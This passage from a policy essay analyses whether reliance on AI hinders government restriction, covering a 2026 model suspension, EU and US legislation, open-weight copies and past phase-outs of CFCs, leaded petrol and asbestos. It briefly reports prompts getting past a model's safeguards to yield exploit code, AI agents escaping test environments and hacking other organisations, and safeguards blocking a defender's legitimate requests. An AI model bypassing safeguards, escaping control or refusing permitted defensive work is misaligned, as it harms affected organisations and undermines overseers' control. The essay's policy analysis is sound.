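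If a US agency had approved an AI system for years, it might similarly have to study how withdrawing approval would harm the system's users before doing so. The study would take time and could give the provider grounds to sue. Dependence would therefore slow the agency's use of its power but not remove that power. Congress could also pass a law withdrawing the system without such a study.

### The suspension of Fable 5

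The US government moved much faster against Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon was itself an investor in Anthropic and had put $13 billion into the company, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

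On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the model. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

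The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department was therefore able to use a power that Congress had not written for this purpose. Congress has also largely exempted export control decisions from the kind of court review under which the government lost *Regents*.

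Anthropic complied but objected. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a clear process. It also said that other public models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

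The company says the filter it trained over the next two weeks blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 took only hours, so even very wide availability did not prevent it: Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But users had only three days to come to rely on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions at firms whose software automatically adopted the newest model. Those firms could switch to another model, though some would first have to check contracts and data rules.

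An order against every Claude model, or against Fable 5 after two years of use, would have tested dependence much better. The Pentagon had built Claude into its work and took seven months to remove it.

The order also does not show that the government would accept a costlier restriction. Suspending one product for less than three weeks costs far less than slowing a whole industry. In September, President Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

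The settlement may have made regulators more reliant on the company they oversee. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a large amount of computing power. Early access should help testers find dangerous capabilities before anyone depends on them. But a testing office that depended on Anthropic's computers might be slower to criticise the company. A public budget for testing would reduce that risk.

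### Europe's new powers

The European Union (EU) has a law written for AI, the AI Act of 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales and, under Article 93, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

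Wide use probably helped to create this power. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators agreed on the final rules in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The 2024 Act fixed the timetable for enforcement, so the growth in use between 2024 and 2026 coincided with the start of enforcement but did not cause it.

The first serious test may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies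 as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Commission can enforce the Act in these cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. The Commission may also hesitate to enforce the Act because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

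None of these obstacles comes from Europeans' dependence on the models. Customers could keep using ChatGPT and Claude after a fine, so the proceedings would test the effect of dependence only if the Commission tried to take a model off the market.

### Later deadlines and exemptions

In July 2026, just before the new enforcement powers took effect, the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, now have until December 2, 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

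The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly how to demonstrate compliance. According to the law firm Cooley, both industry and member states had raised concerns about the pace.

The official reasons for the delay were that regulators and companies were unprepared, not that users could no longer manage without AI. Official reasons can be incomplete, and companies may lobby for a delay whether or not anyone depends on their products. But if dependence had driven the delay, one would expect it to cover the most widely used systems. Instead, the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

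The reason given for one smaller concession is closer to an argument from dependence. Companies whose systems already generated images, audio, video or text received four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output. The regulation's stated reason is to let them adapt "without disrupting the market".

The delay could still make later restriction harder, because of how the Act treats systems that are already on the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current rules:

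| Type of AI system | Exempt at first if on the market before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | by August 2, 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic media (marking duty only) | August 2, 2026 | by December 2, 2026 |
| Parts of large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas | August 2, 2027 | by December 31, 2030 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | the new high-risk deadlines | by August 2, 2030 |
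| Other high-risk systems | the new high-risk deadlines | only after a significant change in design |

A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. When the EU postponed the deadline by 16 months, it extended this exemption to tools launched in those months.

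Legislators wrote the basic exemption in 2024, so it reflects a common legal practice more than dependence on today's AI. It may also matter less than it seems, because companies change AI products often. But the exemption gives a company some reason to keep an old design unchanged, and if customers come to rely on that design, a future government will find it harder to end the exemption.

Public authorities get several extra years to comply, but they still have a final deadline. This is a sensible way to treat systems that people already rely on, because it gives users time to prepare without a permanent exemption.

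Wide use also led to a new restriction in the same regulation, which bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. Legislators cited the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and Cooley notes that it has no exemption for systems already on the market. These systems may have had many users, but legislators had no reason to protect that use because it was itself the harm.

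### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the Fable 5 case shows that the United States also needs a law written for AI. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he calls the export order a "blunt trade instrument" that left no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down.

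After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, so a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

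The bill takes some account of dependence. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version, which could make a restriction less disruptive. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which could give heavily dependent users an argument against it. But the bill would not require those users to keep a fallback, so a firm like Birch could still lay off its trained clerks.

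The emergency power is narrower than the bill's name suggests, because the Secretary could use it only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Incidents include an AI system resisting shutdown, escaping its operator's control, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Fable 5 bypass probably would not have qualified, because the model did what a user asked and caused no known harm.

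As written, the bill might also not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the other main event Lieu uses to argue for it. The breach began in an internal test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this as an open question.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, could apply earlier. According to WLRN, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

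As of late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to override a presidential veto in either chamber.

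Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach came from a company's own tests, so the bill was probably a response more to the growing abilities of AI agents than to the number of people who use them.

Even the prospect of a shutdown power could reduce dependence. In *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, the consultancy Gartner advises companies to design systems that can replace a provider forced offline. Companies that do this would lose less if the government shut down a single provider, which would make the shutdown power less disruptive to use. However, Gartner sells such advice, and its note does not show how many companies follow it.

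### Overriding state laws

American states can restrict AI too, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

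The industry mainly argues that fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave states with difficult rules (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

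That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and it concerns future benefits rather than dependence on existing AI. Hopes for growth can make a government less willing to restrict AI well before anyone relies on it.

Pressure from the federal government and industry has stopped or weakened AI laws in some states. Utah's AI transparency bill passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued. No court had ruled on the suits, so the state still had the legal power to keep its original law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even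 though the industry had asked for a veto.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers, such as outside audits. In November, Trahan proposed that the bill override only weaker state laws, but she has not yet released new text.

AI use grew throughout this period while support for preemption rose and fell, so dependence on AI explains little of the dispute over preemption. The administration's priorities, industry lobbying and elections explain more.

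Preemption also doesn't necessarily reduce governments' total power to restrict AI. Governments could end up with more control than before if Congress replaced state rules with a strong federal power. Overriding state rules without replacing them would leave governments with less control, even if people depended little on AI.

### Review dates and expiring permits

Legislators can write laws that make governments review AI systems before dependence on them grows too far. The mildest of these laws only set a review date. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices regularly, and the Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary update each year which companies and systems it covers. But people can go on using a system if officials review it and do nothing.

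An expiring permit ends on a fixed date unless the provider earns a renewal. This shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the provider. Suppose the regulator in the five-year example may withdraw the system only if harm is more likely than not. It then has to wait until year 4, even if users keep a fallback that makes withdrawal worthwhile from year 2.

If the provider had to renew its permit every year by showing that the probability of harm is below 0.2, it would fail in year 2, when the probability reaches 0.3, before users had built much more of their work around the system. But there would be a 70% chance that the regulator was removing a harmless system. Without the fallback, removal would also do more harm than it was expected to prevent (4 against 3). Expiring permits therefore suit dangerous capabilities better than ordinary office software.

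A fixed term also gives users notice that the system may not always be available, which could weaken a later claim in court but would not automatically defeat it. DACA gave people protection for two years at a time, and the Supreme Court still required officials to consider their reliance, though it said the short terms were relevant to how strong that reliance was.

The greater danger is that governments keep extending the permits. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022. The Commission extended it by a year because the safety assessment was late, then renewed it for ten years after member states failed to agree. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, through a law that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply.

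A regulator could make a permit's expiry more credible by requiring preparation from the start. It could tell the provider of a critical AI system to arrange a drill, a year before the permit ends, in which its main customers work without the system for a few days. If the drill went badly, the regulator could grant one short extension on condition that the customers fix their fallbacks. Without that preparation, refusing to renew the permit on the final day could cause so much disruption that the regulator would probably renew it, whatever it had learned about the harm.

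## Is copying a bigger obstacle to containment than dependence?

A regulator can stop a provider from running its model by refusing to renew a permit, but it cannot stop people who already hold a copy or a rival country that trains a similar model.

Dependence obstructs a restriction by raising C, the losses that the restriction causes, whereas copying lowers H, the harm that the restriction prevents, because the harm continues through the copies.

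### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett lists fifteen developments, or "pathways", that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, including dependence on it, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

The list assumes the kind of restraint described in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. The coalition would also track new chips, restrict research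 that makes training more efficient, and let members check each other's compliance.

Barnett sorts the pathways into four groups:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | – |
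| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can copy and run itself | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

All five "almost impossible" pathways involve knowledge or software, which people can copy very cheaply. Dependence is in the middle category, along with losing track of chips.

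This gives only modest support to the view that copying is the bigger obstacle, because the ratings are Barnett's own judgements and concern how reversible each development is, not how likely. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier development. Scher and colleagues, all from MIRI, argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people can build it safely.

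The ratings also concern restraining future development. If a government wants to withdraw a hosted model whose weights have never leaked, it has no copies to track down, so dependence may well be its main problem.

Barnett does not say when any pathway would pass a "point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, but the measures recommended for now are fairly modest, such as tracking chips, making developers report dangerous capabilities and opening talks with China. Taken alone, the advice to act early could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, since no government can prove that it still has time to wait.

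### How quickly training gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall 1,000-fold is:

t = log(1,000) ÷ log(r)

Suppose a dangerous model takes 16,000 H100s to train today. After a 1,000-fold fall in the compute required, someone could train an equally capable model in the same time on 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring under the proposed agreement.

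The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues' study of models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and gives 16 or 60, depending on the method used to combine the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
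|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

All of these estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and at 2-fold the fall would take ten years. The MIRI post's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

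Small, hidden projects may also benefit less than the table suggests. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern model design cut the compute needed, compared with an older design, about 6-fold in a tiny training run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. If many improvements work best at large scale, a ban on large runs would deprive everyone of part of the gain. Better data may account for much of the rest of the gain, and a ban would also limit the larger models that produce some of that data.

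MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. If frontier development halted, followers would have nothing newer to imitate. But they could still catch up with today's best models, so the halt would have to come before anyone trained a model that was dangerous in itself.

Dependence contributes to this only indirectly. Customers' payments fund research into more efficient training, but once someone publishes a better method, it stays available even if every customer leaves.

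### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in November it published the model's weights. It had first removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The score fell by only about a tenth, so the public model is still very good at hacking.

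Moonshot had to act during training because anyone who downloads a model can remove filters added later, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out. A skill the model never fully learned is harder to restore, although a group with enough data and computing power might manage it.

Moonshot said that it aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard loosens each time a closed model gets better at hacking, because Moonshot can then release a more capable open model and still meet it.

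Open models follow closed ones quite closely. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The gap can be wider for particular skills. The institute found Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, well behind at cyberattacks, but still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

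The lag sets a deadline for anyone who wants to withdraw a hosted model. Suppose a company releases one with a dangerous new skill, and an open model matches it five months later. If users could give up the hosted model in a month, a quick order to withdraw it might contain the skill for a while, and would at least give potential victims time to prepare. If withdrawal took seven months, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude did, the open copy would arrive first. Dependence would then undermine containment by delaying withdrawal, even if users would eventually have managed without the model.

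Someone with a copy of a large model may lack the hardware to run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Another needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Open models that fit on a single server or chip are noticeably weaker. Most people therefore use the largest open models through cloud companies, which a government could order to stop offering them. That would cut off many casual users, though well-equipped groups could keep running their own copies.

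Even if a developer never released a model, it is hard to convince a rival that the model has been withdrawn. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers also save intermediate versions. Barnett writes that nobody has yet found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

### What acting alone costs

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. David Sacks, the White House adviser, argues that China's progress means the United States should not slow itself down with excessive regulation (NDTV).

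To see how rivalry and dependence combine, suppose a capability will do 10 units of harm to a country. If the country restricts it alone, it prevents 30% of the harm and loses 2 units of advantage to its rivals. If the rivals join in, the restriction prevents 90% and the country loses no advantage. Giving up the capability also costs its own users 3 units if they depend on it only a little, and 12 if they depend on it heavily. The net benefit of the restriction is then:

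| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 | 3 − 12 − 2 = −11 |
| Acting with rivals | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 12 = −3 |

With these invented numbers, the restriction is worthwhile only if users have good fallbacks, so that dependence is low, and rivals join through a treaty. If the harm were larger, at 40 units, a country with low dependence would gain even by acting alone (12 − 3 − 2 = 7).

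In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would agree to a moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that make AI dangerous. They also think a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They instead expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner a decisive advantage.

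*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents deterrence as promising, but argues that it would probably slow AI rather than halt it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. Deterrence does little about a capability already in wide use, since sabotaging one project leaves existing copies intact.

Barnett is somewhat more hopeful about treaties and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspecting AI would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would need to check military data centres and research programmes whose products are easy to copy.

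The two countries do share some fears. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws (The Indian Express). A government that bans exports of a capability can still keep it for itself, so an export ban is much easier to accept than mutual restraint.

### Chips are easier to control than copies

The same governments can control chips much better. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, using equipment from a handful of suppliers, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Most AI computing power is also in fairly few large data centres. However, smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and there are so many chips that even a small share could be enough for a secret training run.

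In November 2026 the United States extended its control to chips already abroad. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

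The rule can also reach chips installed abroad years ago. An owner who starts renting them out in this way needs American permission (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Operators who already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. No government could enforce such a rule on downloaded weights. A chip stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and eventually needs replacing, so its owner has reason to stay on good terms with the supplier's government.

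The rule exempts one established application, the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This is consistent with dependence making officials more cautious about restricting them, although these systems may also have seemed less dangerous.

The rule may not survive in its present form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. That history could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

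Even if it survives, the rule is better at limiting large training runs than the use of existing models. A company could stay below 750 chips and still run several copies of Kimi K3. The rule also restrains only America's rivals. It may slow Chinese developers, but it gives them more reason to want Chinese-made chips. If China succeeds in making them, chip production will no longer be concentrated enough for chip controls to work.

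### When people rely on the copies

For users, an open-weight model can be an excellent fallback. Birch, the insurer that let its trained clerks go, could download one and run it on rented machines if its provider disappeared. But if a government wanted to withdraw the capability itself, Birch's fallback would still provide it.

Hugging Face relied on this kind of fallback during the cyberattack on it. Safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it turned to GLM, an open Chinese model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Restricting open models can therefore hurt defenders as well as attackers.

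Restrictions on hosted models can also drive people to open-weight ones. In July 2026, soon after the suspension of Fable 5, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that Washington's unpredictable approach to access was encouraging companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Price was probably a stronger reason, since a typical test task cost $2.75 on Fable and $0.04 on the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

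Whatever the reason, businesses moved to Chinese models quickly. These models' share of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026 (@IT). OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, and a firm that chooses models in a marketplace can probably switch more easily than most.

Later that month the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing limits on open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, so the letter does not show how much ordinary users would have lost. Still, reliance on copies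 seems to have helped protect them in this case. A ban could have stopped most American firms from using the weights openly, even though it could not have recalled them.

### Halting training while people keep using AI

Barnett's proposal to halt training but leave existing models in use largely avoids the conflict with dependent users. Birch, for example, would keep its assistant and lose only possible future improvements. Investors would lose more, since many data centres make sense as investments only if AI keeps improving and demand keeps growing.

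Barnett assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running. But a model could be harmless to its users and still be able to do AI research. Thousands of copies could then find more efficient training methods without any large training run, and governments would have to monitor how people use AI, including on small clusters. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt that every model now running is safe enough to leave running.

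Limits on research may be the hardest part of a halt to enforce. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need them, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving. One proposal is to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That may be feasible while few people can advance frontier AI, but it would seriously intrude on scientists who had done nothing wrong, and some might move to countries that refused to take part.

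Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, expose some sensitive information and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. They accept the drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, has much less reason to accept them.

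For that reader, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) offers a narrower option. Developers would release a model's weights only if the model passed concrete safety tests, and would otherwise limit or postpone the release. This would leave research legal and most users unaffected. But it would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company kept for itself or that thieves stole.

A halt in training would also not stop dependence from growing. Firms would keep building their work around the permitted models, so if researchers discovered ten years later that one of them was dangerous, withdrawing it would be far more disruptive than it would be today. A government that adopted the halt would therefore have good reason to require critical users to keep and test non-AI fallbacks while the existing models still seemed safe.

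## Have societies withdrawn other technologies they depended on?

Today's AI assistants are too new for anyone to have withdrawn one after ten years of reliance. The nearest evidence comes from older technologies that governments tried to remove when millions of people were already using them, some much faster than others. Rich countries stopped making the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer about eight years after signing a treaty to limit them. The United States tried to ban asbestos in 1989, and the last deadline in its current phase-out is the end of 2037.

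### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the late 1980s the world made more than a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring.

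The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and substitutes appeared, governments agreed to stop using CFCs completely and brought the date forward. The United States ended production and imports on January 1, 1996, apart from a few exempt uses, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

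According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. A year later it announced that it would stop making CFCs. New evidence helped change the company's position, but DuPont was also developing replacements it could sell to the same customers. An AI company ordered to give up a capability altogether would have no replacement to sell.

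The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and the US Environmental Protection Agency notes that a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change. The treaty also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined. By 2010 the world had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

Removing CFCs from asthma inhalers took much longer. In the late 1990s manufacturers still used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). That was under 1% of the world's former production for all purposes. The United States had to apply to the treaty's members every year for an exemption. An industry account, *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, reports that use fell to about 300 tonnes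 in 2013 and predicted that the exemptions would end after 2015.

So the yearly renewals did not become permanent, but patients switched to inhalers with new propellants rather than going without. The new propellants, called HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. By the early 1970s nearly all American petrol contained it. Lead is especially harmful to children's developing brains, and it had killed workers at the plants that made the additive as early as 1924, but industry disputed the danger to the public for decades. Better evidence came from blood tests, which showed that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third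 between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less of it.

The EPA first ordered reductions in the lead content of petrol in 1973. From 1975, most new cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but stop working if lead coats them, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. As drivers replaced their old cars, fewer people each year needed leaded petrol.

In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year. It estimated that this would cost roughly $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits worth several times that. Refiners paid first and could pass the cost on to drivers. Those that struggled to meet the limits could buy lead allowances from refiners that met them more easily. The final US ban for road vehicles took effect in January 1996, more than 22 years after the first rules, but refiners had removed most of the lead long before. Algeria, the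 last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Some of their engines need its high octane rating, and a replacement fuel has to be safe in every type of engine that will use it.

The American government made its ban on leaded petrol much easier by first ensuring that unleaded petrol was widely available and that new cars needed it. It then waited for old cars to wear out before banning the remaining leaded fuel. A regulator could do something similar with AI, for example by requiring all newly installed hospital software to work without a particular model, then withdrawing the model once hospitals had replaced most of their older software.

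### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, wear and corrosion. American use peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973. Around that time, 31% went into vinyl flooring, 27% into cement pipe and 10% into roofing, according to Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2021), a review for the US Geological Survey. Workers who inhale the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later.

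The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it ordered companies to stop making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and would cost $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life.

Asbestos companies sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce the risk enough. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) wrote that the agency had only compared having no further rules with having no asbestos manufacturing. It had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost, so it could not show that a ban was necessary.

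The court also looked at individual products. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128–227 million, or $43–76 million per life, many times the average for the whole ban. Some products had no substitute, and the likely substitutes for others might themselves cause cancer, a risk the EPA had declined to weigh. Smith accepted that a ban can push companies to invent alternatives, but he wanted a stronger case for banning a product before an alternative existed.

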